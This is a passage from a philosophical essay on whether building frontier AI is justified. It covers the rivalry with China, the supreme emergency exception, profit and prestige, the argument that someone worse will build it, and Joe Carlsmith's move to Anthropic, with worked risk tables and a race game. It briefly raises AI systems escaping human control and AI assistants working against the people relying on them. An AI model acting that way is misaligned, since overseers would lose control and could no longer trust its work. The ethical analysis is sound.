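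### Keeping an authoritarian rival from dominance

Amodei argues that dictators are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and many people will refuse some of them. Powerful AI could replace those people with autonomous drones, surveillance of all electronic communication, and propaganda fitted to each citizen. A country far ahead of the rest could also subdue them, and Amodei fears that this, combined with repression at home, could produce a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably prevent this, since AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He also thinks a balance between several powers would not be enough, because each could still repress its own population.

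Anthropic develops the argument through two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on advanced chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese Communist Party uses them for hacking and military power, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic adds that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would test models less before release and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results.

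A country can keep its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. Two of the three policies Anthropic recommends, on chips and on distillation, work by holding China back, and the third promotes exports of American AI. Amodei wants democracies to "spend" some of their lead on building AI more carefully. His argument therefore supports staying ahead, which requires less than going as fast as possible.

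This aim helps justify building frontier AI only if a lead would prevent what Amodei fears, and Anthropic's better scenario gives reason to doubt that it would. In that scenario, Chinese developers match the American models of 2028 by 2029 or 2030, so the lead would delay automated repression in China without ruling it out. Anthropic expects democracies to use the delay to set norms and gain leverage over Beijing, but is vaguer about why Beijing would then accept limits on what it does at home. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating such beliefs as doctrine and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all.

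The case also requires democracies to be safer owners of powerful AI. Anthropic says elected governments should be responsible for the rules. Bass accepts that voters can punish a reckless leader, but points out that a nuclear crisis leaves no time to consult a legislature, so an American president would then be almost as unchecked as a Chinese one. AI could also weaken democratic control more gradually. Amodei ranks democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he fears, because a government with powerful AI would need few people to carry out its orders and could do without those who might refuse. He also fears AI companies. He would forbid governments to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. Without effective limits like these, a country's elections would be a much weaker reason to want it to win.

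#### Repression at home and threats abroad

Some critics think this argument confuses authoritarianism, which is about how a government treats its own people, with the aggression that other countries need to worry about. For example, Anthropic describes facial recognition and mass data collection in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, but this does not show that China would attack another country.

Anthropic says that the Chinese government hacks foreign companies and governments, and that exports of Chinese surveillance technology help other autocrats suppress dissent. If so, other countries have good reason to protect their networks and discourage those exports. But powerful states commonly spy and sell arms, and doing so does not amount to a plan to rule the world.

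Amodei could also answer that repression within a country's borders matters too, since he thinks Chinese citizens are its most likely victims. That is true, but it changes the aim from self-defence to rescue. A rescuer should expect to help the people in danger, and a delay of a year or two might help them very little. They would also share the danger if a race ended in war or in AI systems escaping human control.

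Chinese officials and state media reply that the Americans' real aim is to preserve their own dominance. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development worldwide and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering". *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". China's Commerce Ministry, responding to American complaints about distillation, accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". *Global Times* had made a similar charge in 2025 in *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*.

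The Chinese government's complaint has some basis, though the government has an obvious interest in looser controls. In the scenario Anthropic prefers, the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Preventing Chinese dominance does not require so large an advantage. Someone in Brazil has reason to oppose domination by any country, but that is no reason to help the United States achieve it.

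Anthropic says that it is concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people, and that a large American lead would make cooperation on safety more likely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asks what that cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

#### Supreme emergency

The gravest version of the rivalry argument resembles what Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, in which a state may temporarily set aside even the rule against attacking innocent people. As Bass explains the idea, the enemy must be close to winning, and its victory must threaten something far worse than an ordinary defeat.

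Nazi Germany is the standard example. The philosopher John Rawls, who adopted Walzer's idea, thought it could justify Britain's bombing of German cities, but only while the military danger was greatest. He dated that period from the French defeat in June 1940 to the autumn of 1941, when Soviet forces had held off the invaders, or at the latest to the German defeat at Stalingrad in 1943. In his view, the justification lapsed once Germany was no longer winning, although the Nazis were as evil as before. Neither Walzer nor Rawls thought the exception covered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

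Walzer applied a looser standard to the Cold War, when he thought the danger of totalitarian rule could justify threatening nuclear retaliation. The philosopher Henry Shue objected that only the extermination or enslavement of a nation could count as a grave enough danger, and feared that a wider exception would destroy the restraints on war. In 2020, Bass thought that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin was more threatening than Napoleon, whom Walzer had ruled out as a grave enough threat.

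A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would meet the first condition, if it were a realistic prospect. The second is harder to satisfy, because the United States is in a very different position from Britain in 1940. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead, and cited a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power that year as the American company Nvidia.

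Amodei could reply that waiting for visible danger would be a mistake, because AI helps to build its own successors and a small lead could soon become impossible to close. Bass anticipates this kind of reasoning about nuclear weapons. States that fear an emergency want to start building early, and they keep their weapons long after the danger has passed. An exception that begins before the emergency and continues after it is an ordinary policy. Fear of a future dictatorship can still be a reason to prepare, as Fabre's prospective duty suggests, but the usual limits on what a state may do to outsiders would apply.

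Developers may not need the emergency exception anyway. Walzer used it to excuse deliberately attacking civilians or threatening to kill them, whereas a developer that trains a model normally imposes only a risk of harm that it hopes to avoid. A developer would need the exception only if its project failed the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality, so the public should be suspicious when a developer appeals to it.

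Even in a real emergency, Bass would expect a state that acquired the bomb to have exhausted every other reasonable option, to answer to its own citizens, and never to use the weapons for blackmail or self-promotion. The state should also work to get rid of them once the danger ended. That last duty would be hard to apply to AI, because by then businesses and hospitals would depend on the same systems.

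### Cures, growth and knowledge

Anthropic hopes for "astonishing breakthroughs in medicine, invention, and economic growth". Amodei suggests that AI could raise economic growth to 10 to 20 per cent a year. An economy would double in about seven years at the lower rate and in under four at the higher. Unlike a lead over China, these benefits don't depend on who achieves them first, since a cure found in Shanghai would work equally well in Chicago.

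Just war theory rarely accepts aims like cures or economic growth as grounds for war. A state may fight to prevent a grave wrong, but disease is not a wrong that anyone commits, so a state may not invade its neighbour to obtain a medicine, however many lives the medicine would save. Training a model is not an act of war, though, and societies accept some danger from vaccines, roads and power stations because of their benefits. Cures and growth are therefore ordinary reasons for accepting risk. They can be very strong, but they don't give a developer the special permission that self-defence can.

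How strongly these aims justify building frontier AI depends on whether AI delivers the benefits and whether those benefits reach the people who bear the danger. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. For example, a model might propose a thousand promising drugs in a week, but patients would still have to wait for trials and manufacturing.

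Growth may also leave many people worse off. Amodei himself predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also expects personal fortunes in the trillions, and worries that ordinary citizens will lose political influence once the economy no longer depends on their work. A patient who cannot afford a cure gains nothing from its discovery, so benefit to her cannot help justify exposing her to danger.

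The best reply is that governments can redistribute wealth and that people will also die if AI is delayed. Amodei supports economic intervention by governments and says those who profit most should be willing to give away their wealth. Both proposals are reasonable, but they depend on decisions that governments and rich people have yet to make. A developer who justifies building AI by saying it will benefit everyone should therefore count only the share of the benefits that people are likely to receive, and support policies that would increase that share.

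Knowledge matters partly because it leads to cures and inventions, and partly for its own sake. AI systems have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, and a proof can be worth having even if nobody uses it. But someone with no interest in mathematics could reasonably refuse to risk her life for a proof. Curiosity is a good reason to do safe research and can add to the case for research that other aims already justify.

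### Commercial advantage

Companies rarely cite profit to justify themselves to the people they endanger, but they openly discuss it as a strength. Anthropic counts revenue and financing among America's advantages over China because they fund the investment frontier AI requires. Amodei writes that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", and he regards this as a trap because so much money makes even simple restraints hard to impose.

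A company might pursue revenue as an end in itself. This is a normal business aim, and harmless enough when customers pay for something useful and nobody else is in danger. But it gives outsiders no reason to accept a serious risk, because the shareholders would collect the gains. To justify that risk, the company would have to appeal to the benefits to its customers or the public.

Revenue can also be a means to other aims. A company might sell models to pay for research on controlling them, or to become important enough that governments listen when it asks for regulation. The value of the money then depends on the value of the research or influence. This could justify building the models only if the company spent enough of the money in this way, could not have done the same work with safer funding, and reduced danger through that work by more than its products increased it.

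The problem with this defence is that making money can displace the aim it was meant to serve. Research on a frontier model requires a frontier model, which requires more revenue, which requires a new product that can beat the competition. The company never has enough money to stop. It could reply that safety researchers need to study the most capable systems, and that a company close to bankruptcy has little influence. This may well be right, but it would be more convincing if the company said in advance how much revenue it needed and what it would do with any surplus.

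The aims of earning revenue and competing with China are hard to separate when the same policy serves both. Controls that weaken Chinese laboratories also help American companies by weakening their competitors. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the contest with China a convenient shield against efforts to restrain the technology industry. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a researcher asks whose agendas the rivalry serves. It is fair to question these motives, but a warning about China can be true even if a company profits from it.

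Some people dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, replies that Amodei can need to satisfy investors and still care about other things. Amodei points out that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during a year in which it supported regulation and export controls, even when these conflicted with government policy. Speaking out did not ruin the company, so that year provides little evidence of what Anthropic would do if satisfying investors seriously conflicted with its other aims.

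### Prestige and being first

The American government often describes AI as something to win. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House spoke of achieving "global dominance" and said America must win "just like we won the space race", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

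Comparing AI to the space race does not help the case for taking large risks. When American astronauts reached the Moon first, the Soviet Union lost prestige, but its citizens were no less safe. If the AI race is like that, the winner mostly gains prestige, which is a poor reason to endanger anybody. If losing would expose Americans to foreign domination, then the aim is security, and talk of winning adds nothing to it. Amodei mocks such talk when people use it to defend selling chips to China, comparing them to someone who sells nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasts that Boeing made the casings. Anthropic likewise warns in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finishing line, though the paper ends with the hope that democracies will be "winning in 2028".

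National prestige was also a motive for building the bomb. Bass reports that Charles de Gaulle saw French nuclear weapons as a way to rank among the great powers, and that India wanted to repudiate colonialism and show what its scientists could do. Bass asks why all humanity should accept risks for the "parochial glorification" of one nation. Even if every nation were equally entitled to pursue glory, he argues, that would not explain why countries that abstain should bear the danger. He suggests that a country could instead seek prestige by finding the first treatment for fatal prion diseases or landing somebody on Mars.

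India's case shows that a nation's pursuit of standing can sometimes benefit other countries too. Every country can be treated as an equal, whereas one country's gain in rank is another's loss. A world in which former colonies have a full say is also fairer to everyone. A poorer country that builds its own AI to be taken seriously therefore has a better argument than a superpower defending its rank. But it could gain recognition in safer ways, such as through a real vote on international rules for AI.

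Standing can also bring influence. The Action Plan predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards, and good standards would benefit people everywhere. But that benefit depends on what the standards are, so outsiders should ask to see them before supporting the country that hopes to write them.

### Testing mixed aims

Most large projects have several aims, and it would be unreasonable to demand that all of them be noble. We can ask whether the effort would continue at the same pace if its nobler aim were achieved another way. Suppose China and the United States agreed to limit their most capable systems, and inspectors could verify compliance. A company that had hurried only to prevent Chinese dominance would then slow down. If it carried on as before, it must have had another reason to hurry.

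The test can mislead when a project has more than one good aim. A laboratory might work on both cyber defence and new medicines, and continue for the sake of the medicines after the software was safe. This would not make its concern for defence a pretext. It is better to imagine that safer methods had achieved all the project's public aims. Whatever pace the laboratory still kept up would be due to profit, prestige or habit.

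The answer can also be a matter of degree. If the company would slow by a tenth, the fear of China explains only a small part of its speed, and the company should not cite that fear to defend all of it. Amodei's plan to use a lead for caution similarly implies that American developers should become more careful as their lead grows. President Trump drew the opposite conclusion in September 2026. He rejected calls for his government to slow development, pointing out that the United States was already ahead.

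Failing the test would not make the project wrong, since on Scanlon's view the medicines might be enough to justify it. But once the threat had gone, the laboratory could no longer cite it and would have to justify its speed by what the medicines require. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a project can easily continue without a new justification after the original threat is gone. Bass observes that the American arsenal has outlived both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

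## The argument that someone worse will build it

Some people who build frontier AI concede that cures and economic growth do not yet justify the danger. They build it anyway because they expect that someone less careful will build it if they don't. Under this replacement argument, the project only has to turn out less badly than what would happen without it, even if it achieves no new good.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, gives a recent version of this argument. He thinks there is an urgent need to debate whether anyone should pursue AGI at this stage, but he observes that rich organisations with doubtful goals are already pursuing it. He concludes that developers with better intentions should not hold back too much. He compares their debate to that of the scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb knowing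 that Germany wanted one too. Rotblat recognised that this reason for building the bomb no longer applied once Germany was no longer a contender.

### The premises

A company can state the argument like this:

1. If we do not build frontier AI, a rival probably will.
2. The rival would take less care, so its system would be more likely to cause a catastrophe.
3. If we build too, we have a good chance of leading, and the leader's precautions will largely determine how safe the result is.
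4. Our taking part does not add more danger than our greater care removes.
5. It is permissible to take part in something dangerous if the danger would otherwise be greater.
6. Therefore we may build frontier AI.

An employee's version is similar:

1. If I turn this job down, the company will hire someone else.
2. That person would do the work with less concern for safety.
3. My taking the job does not make things worse in some other way, for example by lending the company my reputation.
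4. It is permissible to take part in something dangerous if the danger would otherwise be greater.
5. Therefore I may take the job.

The first premise is usually easier to defend for the employee than for the company, because well-paid jobs rarely stay empty. By taking the job, she also keeps someone else out of it, whereas a company that starts to build frontier AI leaves its rival in place and may make that rival hurry by competing with it. "Replacement" therefore describes the employee's situation better than the company's, and the company has more to prove.

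### George and the keener chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find work. He has small children, and his wife's job puts the family under strain. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the colleague points out that the work will continue without him. If he refuses, the post will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

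According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so George should accept the job. Williams expects many readers to doubt that answer. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that we each have a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's.

Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 essay later published in Polish (Glover 2003). He observed that if the excuse were good enough, it would justify almost any wrong, because somebody can always be found to work as a contract killer or run a gas chamber. But he also thought that people who judge acts by their consequences, as he did, cannot easily dismiss it.

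Glover's answer was to examine the side effects more closely. A scientist who refuses weapons work might do something useful instead, whereas the other applicants probably care less about being useful. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues. It also leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and work as slowly as he dared, but Glover warns that he may then become deceitful in the rest of his life. Talanker (2021), in *George the Chemist*, treats the case as a dilemma about sabotage and duplicity, because George would have to hide his opposition to get the post.

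Glover admits that side effects do not always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job, but if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused, it could matter a great deal. Williams also doubts that George would set much of a precedent, because his position is not public enough. A leading AI company is much more like Russell than George. Investors, governments and competitors watch what it does, so it cannot assume that its choice will not affect theirs.

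Later writers on careers turned the excuse into a method for comparing jobs. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013), a charity worker saves ten lives a week, but her replacement would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off if her replacement would have caused the same carbon dioxide emissions, and she makes everybody slightly better off if she causes fewer. MacAskill does not extend this defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

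The subtraction is too simple if it stops at one replacement because, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, replacements form a chain. If George gets the post, his zealous contemporary may go to another weapons laboratory and displace somebody milder there. Similarly, if a cautious engineer beats a reckless one to a job at a careful AI company, the reckless one may go to a company with weaker safeguards, where he can do more damage.

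### Integrity and complicity

In Williams's other example, Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty randomly chosen villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free the others if Jim kills one of them himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will kill all twenty. Williams denies that the answer is obvious, though it would be if only the number of deaths mattered. He does not say that Jim should refuse. He rejects the doctrine that Jim is responsible for Pedro's actions as well as his own, which the lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) call negative responsibility.

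Integrity, in Williams's sense, means living by the commitments that make a person who he is. George's horror of chemical weapons expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary. If he gives up that judgement whenever other people's plans make it hard to keep, he hardly holds it.

Complicity concerns his relation to the victims. A person is complicit in a wrong when she knowingly contributes to it, even if somebody else carries it out. George can still have contributed even if another chemist would have done so in his place. A contribution also doesn't have to be large. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers are just as hungry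 as before. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, an engineer who makes a dangerous model arrive a day sooner can't excuse herself by saying that nobody would notice the difference.

The example of the bandits and the beans does not refute the replacement argument, because each bandit adds to the hunger. Someone who wants to refuse whether or not refusing makes a difference needs a stronger principle. Glover finds one in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn says that a brave man may have to let the lie rule the world, "but not through me" (in the English translation quoted in The Gospel Coalition's *What Can Truth Do in a World Like This?*).

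Glover rejects this principle as a guide to action because it lets people avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. He recalls Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out with an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover also suggests that we admire people like Solzhenitsyn so much that we assume their principle is right, although a person can show fine character in making the wrong decision.

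His criticism is persuasive when nobody doubts that taking part would save nineteen lives. It is less persuasive when the benefit is a guess, as it usually is with AI. Someone who builds a dangerous system needs good evidence that building it makes other people safer, while someone who refuses doesn't need a forecast to show that she isn't endangering anybody. Jim also has the villagers begging him to accept, an advantage that AI companies lack.

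### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the company's argument depends on its premises. Suppose that if the company abstains, a careless rival has an 80% chance of building a powerful system, and that system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company competes, someone is certain to build one, and each side is equally likely to lead. The company's system has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the rival's still has 20%. In the last case, the rivalry makes both sides cut corners, which raises each risk by a fifth.

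| Case | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| We abstain | 0.8 × 20% | 16% |
| We compete, and rivalry adds no danger | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% | 15% |
| We compete, and rivalry raises both risks by a fifth | 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 24% | 18% |

Although we are twice as careful as the rival, competing lowers the total risk by at most one percentage point, because it gives up the 20% chance that nobody builds the system if we abstain. If the rivalry raises our risk and the rival's by just one fifteenth, that benefit disappears. If it raises them by a fifth, competing is more dangerous than abstaining.

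Integrity and complicity concern the risk that we would cause ourselves. In the second case, our own system accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points if we compete and none if we abstain. A person who cares only about consequences would compete because that lowers the total risk from 16% to 15%, while a person who follows Solzhenitsyn would abstain to keep her own contribution at zero. Somebody who takes both into account could reasonably ask for a reduction of more than one point before adding a 5% risk of her own.

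### Carlsmith's decision

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained frankly how someone can accept most of the case against building frontier AI and still join a company that builds it. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, eventually leading a team that studied the prospects and dangers of advanced AI. He was about to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written specification of how Claude should behave.

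Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk. He also doesn't believe anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without losing control of it. The best plan he knows, as he describes it, depends either on luck or on getting weaker AI systems to solve the safety problem in a hurry. People would struggle to check those systems' work, and some of the systems might be working against them.

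He therefore denies that medical, economic and other direct benefits currently justify developing superintelligence. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. In his view, any viable justification must appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it instead, but he warns that some of these appeals are bad too, such as wanting to be "part of the action". In principle there is a clear solution, which he calls capability restraint. Governments and companies would make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He writes that no company would have permission to try in a wiser and better coordinated world, but he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the world as it is.

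His first reason for joining is that he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A leading developer can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, publish what it learns about safety, show governments the evidence, and support regulation or a pause. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by helping to speed up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that a fair comparison would include what its staff would be doing elsewhere. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple it commercially.

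His own choice does not depend on that estimate. He says a person who joins an institution should expect by default to strengthen whatever it already does, but that their own work may have the opposite effect. He knows people whose safety work seems right to him even though their employers are probably doing harm. He thinks his background suits the work on Claude, and he wants to see firsthand the industry he has written about. His case for taking the job is therefore stronger than George's, because it depends more on the good he could do there than on the faults of whoever would otherwise get the job.

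He accepts that his move has drawbacks. It adds to the growing concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, and the public may read it as an endorsement, which is partly why he published his disagreements. He has agreed to get approval for what he writes about his work there but may otherwise write freely. If the job stopped him from writing freely, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

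One commenter on the post called it a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and said Carlsmith had ignored the obvious option of campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. He does discuss working for restraint from outside AI companies, and answers that companies can promote restraint too. But he says little about what he could have achieved elsewhere, and chose not to explain his thinking about it. Readers therefore cannot check how he compared that with what he could achieve at Anthropic, which is the comparison that matters most to his decision.

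Money raises another difficulty. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe and he could lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares fall, but conceded that some risk of distorted judgement would remain.

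Others doubt that one more conscientious employee changes much. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no laboratory has a workable way of aligning AI that is smarter than people, that an extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds substantially, and that a strict contract might stop her from taking a useful discovery elsewhere. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, is more favourable. It considers such jobs an important option for people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but says their impact is hard to assess. If so, an applicant seldom knows that someone worse would do the job instead.

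### An argument open to every competitor

Each of two rival companies can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, though at most one can be right. A company knows its own precautions in detail and sees its rival's mostly from outside, so it can easily mistake its own ignorance of the rival's safeguards for evidence that there are none. Van Belle would exempt developers with benign intentions from holding back, but nearly every developer would claim the exemption.

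The worked example shows how this mistake can increase the risk. Suppose each company thinks its own system would carry a risk of 10% and the other's 20%, when in truth each would carry a risk of 15%. If one company abstained, the other would still build with probability 0.8, so each believes that competing lowers the total risk from 16% to 15%. In fact, one company abstaining would lower it from 15% to 12%. Both calculate correctly, but each underestimates its own risk and overestimates its rival's. A company that relies on the replacement argument should therefore have someone with no stake in the answer compare its precautions with its rival's.

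A natural response is to ask what would happen if everybody reasoned this way. Glover considers this test and reports an objection by the philosopher David Lyons, who held that a proper test must describe the act fully. On his view, we should ask what would happen if every scientist took the weapons job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. That general practice does no more harm than the single act, so the test adds nothing. But Lyons's objection works less well for a race. If two companies each build because the other will, each describes its situation accurately, but together they have created it. They could both stop, so neither can tell the public that the danger was coming anyway.

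Acting on the argument can also help make it true. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* claims that OpenAI's push to build and apply ever larger models led Google and others to copy and compete with it, and that Anthropic seemed to be on a similar path. The claim is hard to prove, since Google might have done the same without OpenAI. But the mechanism is plausible, because a successful model shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. Glover calls such effects spirals, in which each person who does something makes others more likely to do it. Spirals also work in reverse. If our abstaining lowered the rival's chance of building from 80% to 70%, the total risk would fall to 14%, below the 15% we could achieve by competing even without cutting corners.

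Employees can start a spiral too. Each respected safety researcher who joins a frontier company makes it easier for the next one to join, and easier for the company to call itself responsible. Those who leave public advocacy or independent research to join may be hard to replace. In *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, a forum discussion about careers, one participant argues that advice can be sound for an individual but irresponsible when given to everybody. He says a political movement that loses a committed activist may not find another. MacAskill's subtraction can therefore count against taking the job. If a company would fill the post within a month but nobody would take over the campaign for a treaty, the applicant makes more difference by staying outside.

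### Rivals who would go ahead regardless

Some critics compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On certain theories of rational choice, Anthropic should then follow the policy it would want every developer to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that this works only with competitors whose decisions are linked to Anthropic's in the right way. Some current and potential developers profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever Anthropic or anyone else did. He mentions that some theories might require Anthropic to follow the policy these competitors would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds that less natural.

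He is right that one cannot set a good example to somebody who isn't looking. In the worked example, if we abstain and the rival is certain to build, the risk is 20%. Competing lowers it to 18%, even after corner-cutting from the rivalry raises both risks by a fifth. With that much corner-cutting, competing lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of building is above 90%.

A rival may be determined to build the system but unable to. If a developer is two years behind and catches up mainly by copying the leaders, it will speed up if they do, and some of its progress would stop if they stopped. The leaders' work is then part of what makes it dangerous. The argument helps only against a rival that could build the system soon without such help. A company making this argument would have to show that a particular competitor could do so, not just that reckless people exist somewhere.

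One determined rival doesn't excuse everyone else from trying to restrain it, either. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic should be ready to support a collective halt, and that it might one day have to leave the race on its own. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure. A commenter asked him what conditions would make leaving a good idea. The argument's premises suggest some: the rival stops or falls far behind, an independent comparison finds Anthropic no safer, or Anthropic's competing adds more danger than its care removes. A company that makes the argument seriously could publish its own list in advance.

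## Whether racing is necessary: the alternatives

A government can make the replacement argument for a whole country by claiming that if it doesn't reach AGI first, a worse regime will. But a government has more options than a company. It can negotiate with the rival, threaten it, restrict what the rival can buy, or set a slower pace for every developer in its own territory. Racing is necessary only if none of these would work.

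To decide whether racing is necessary, we have to compare it with the alternatives, asking how likely each is to achieve the aim and how much harm it risks. The danger to the country, however grave, cannot settle this by itself. Racing fails this test if a safer course would protect the country about as well. It may also fail if the safer course would protect the country slightly less well, since a small gain in security might not be worth a much larger chance of disaster.

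The prospect of success belongs in the same comparison, though just war theorists usually list it separately from necessity. A patient who has run out of other treatments doesn't need an operation that would fail too. Similarly, a race that cannot provide security isn't necessary for security, even if the alternatives look poor.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they first reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions:

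1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controlled AGI while its competitors did not would have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The second assumption rests on the idea that AGI could do most kinds of work. A country with many such systems could speed up its economy and research, then turn that advantage into military power. Supporters of racing add that a slower programme might not be much safer, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may soon need them as assistants. Many also expect AI to accelerate its own development, so that a country a few months ahead could soon be too far ahead to catch.

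Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the choice as a game between two countries, each of which either races or holds back. They score the outcomes and then revise the scores three times as their argument proceeds. These are the scores for our own country:

| Outcome | Case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding the gains from cooperation |
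|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original scores describe a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing gives us 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gives us 2 instead of 0. Yet both countries would prefer holding back together to racing together.

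The first revision lowers the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1. Even if engineers learned to make AGI obey its owners, the owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which a country cannot speed up the way it can speed up software development.

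Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous achieves little if nobody is willing to hold the model back. Researchers do learn from powerful systems, but if development runs twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it. This is a strong reply to the claim that safety depends on progress at the frontier. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, though, because a developer facing a racer still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

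### Whether winning would bring security

The next revision lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because reaching AGI first might not bring dominance. For example, if AI progress were measured in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29, so the winner would need a long lead to dominate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons a long lead may be hard to get. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead, and followers can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal its model. AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 can withstand a determined and well-resourced state. A country that expected to lose could sabotage its rival's data centres or fire missiles at them. Even a real lead in software might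 take a long time to turn into the large numbers of drones and other weapons an army needs.

None of this is conclusive, because AI that found better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns and might help companies defend themselves against theft. But if AI improved itself so fast that one country pulled far ahead, that country could lose control of the systems that gave it the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances.

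These doubts weaken the fear of losing as well as the hope of winning. If a small lead does not bring dominance, a country narrowly behind is not at the leader's mercy. A country that wants only to avoid domination therefore needs to stay close to the leader, which may require continued development, but it does not need to finish first. The best argument against relying on this is that a gap of a few months might suddenly widen. Nobody knows how likely that is, so a cautious government would watch for signs of it rather than treat it as certain from the start.

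### How much the rival's response matters

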